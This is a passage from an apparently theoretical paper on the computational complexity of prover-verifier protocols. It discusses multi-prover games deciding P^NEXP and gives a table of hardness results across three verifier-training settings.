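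If the utility gap is polynomial, these protocols decide exactly P^NEXP, the problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve with a NEXP oracle. This class contains NEXP, which cooperating provers reach if they can't communicate, and EXP, which competing provers reach in refereed games. The additional power comes from asking questions in sequence, each depending on the last answer. Provers who share their earnings might answer one question falsely to earn more on later ones. Chen, McCauley and Singh prevent this by giving each prover a reason to answer correctly at every stage.

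These protocols don't need a truthful prover, but they assume that the provers have unlimited computing power and always play a particularly demanding kind of equilibrium. Since P^NEXP contains EXP, no polynomial-time algorithm can compute the answer that equilibrium play would give in every such game. Paying several AI systems in this way would therefore not make hard questions easy for them to answer.

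### Results and the three cases

In the table below, "lower bound" means that the problem is at least this hard for some verifier architectures. All hardness results are worst-case.

| Result | Fixed verifier | Verifier commits first | Both learn at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding an accepted message is NP-hard | Applies | Applies to the prover's reply | Applies to the prover's reply |
| The best acceptance rate in a long conversation is PSPACE-complete | Applies if the prover can use any plan | Applies to the prover's reply, with the same proviso | Applies to the prover's reply, with the same proviso |
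| The exact value of a zero-sum game is EXP-complete | Does not apply | Lower bound for mixtures, but not for measured accuracy | Lower bound for exact equilibria only |
| Approximating the value of a zero-sum game is promise-S2p-complete | Does not apply | Lower bound for mixtures | Lower bound |
| Committing to one network is Σ2p-complete | Does not apply | Applies if ties favour the verifier and its architecture can be arbitrary | Does not apply |
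| Deciding whether a good equilibrium exists is Σ2p-complete | Does not apply | Does not apply | The upper bound applies, but the hardness proof uses other payoffs |
| Best responses alone can require time of order √N | Does not apply, as one best response is enough | Lower bound for mixtures if the players see only payoffs | Lower bound if the players see only payoffs |
| Several paid provers can decide P^NEXP | Applies if the provers have unlimited computing power | Does not apply | Does not apply |
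| An efficient honest prover makes the search for an equilibrium unnecessary | Applies if the verifier is sound | Does not apply | Does not apply |
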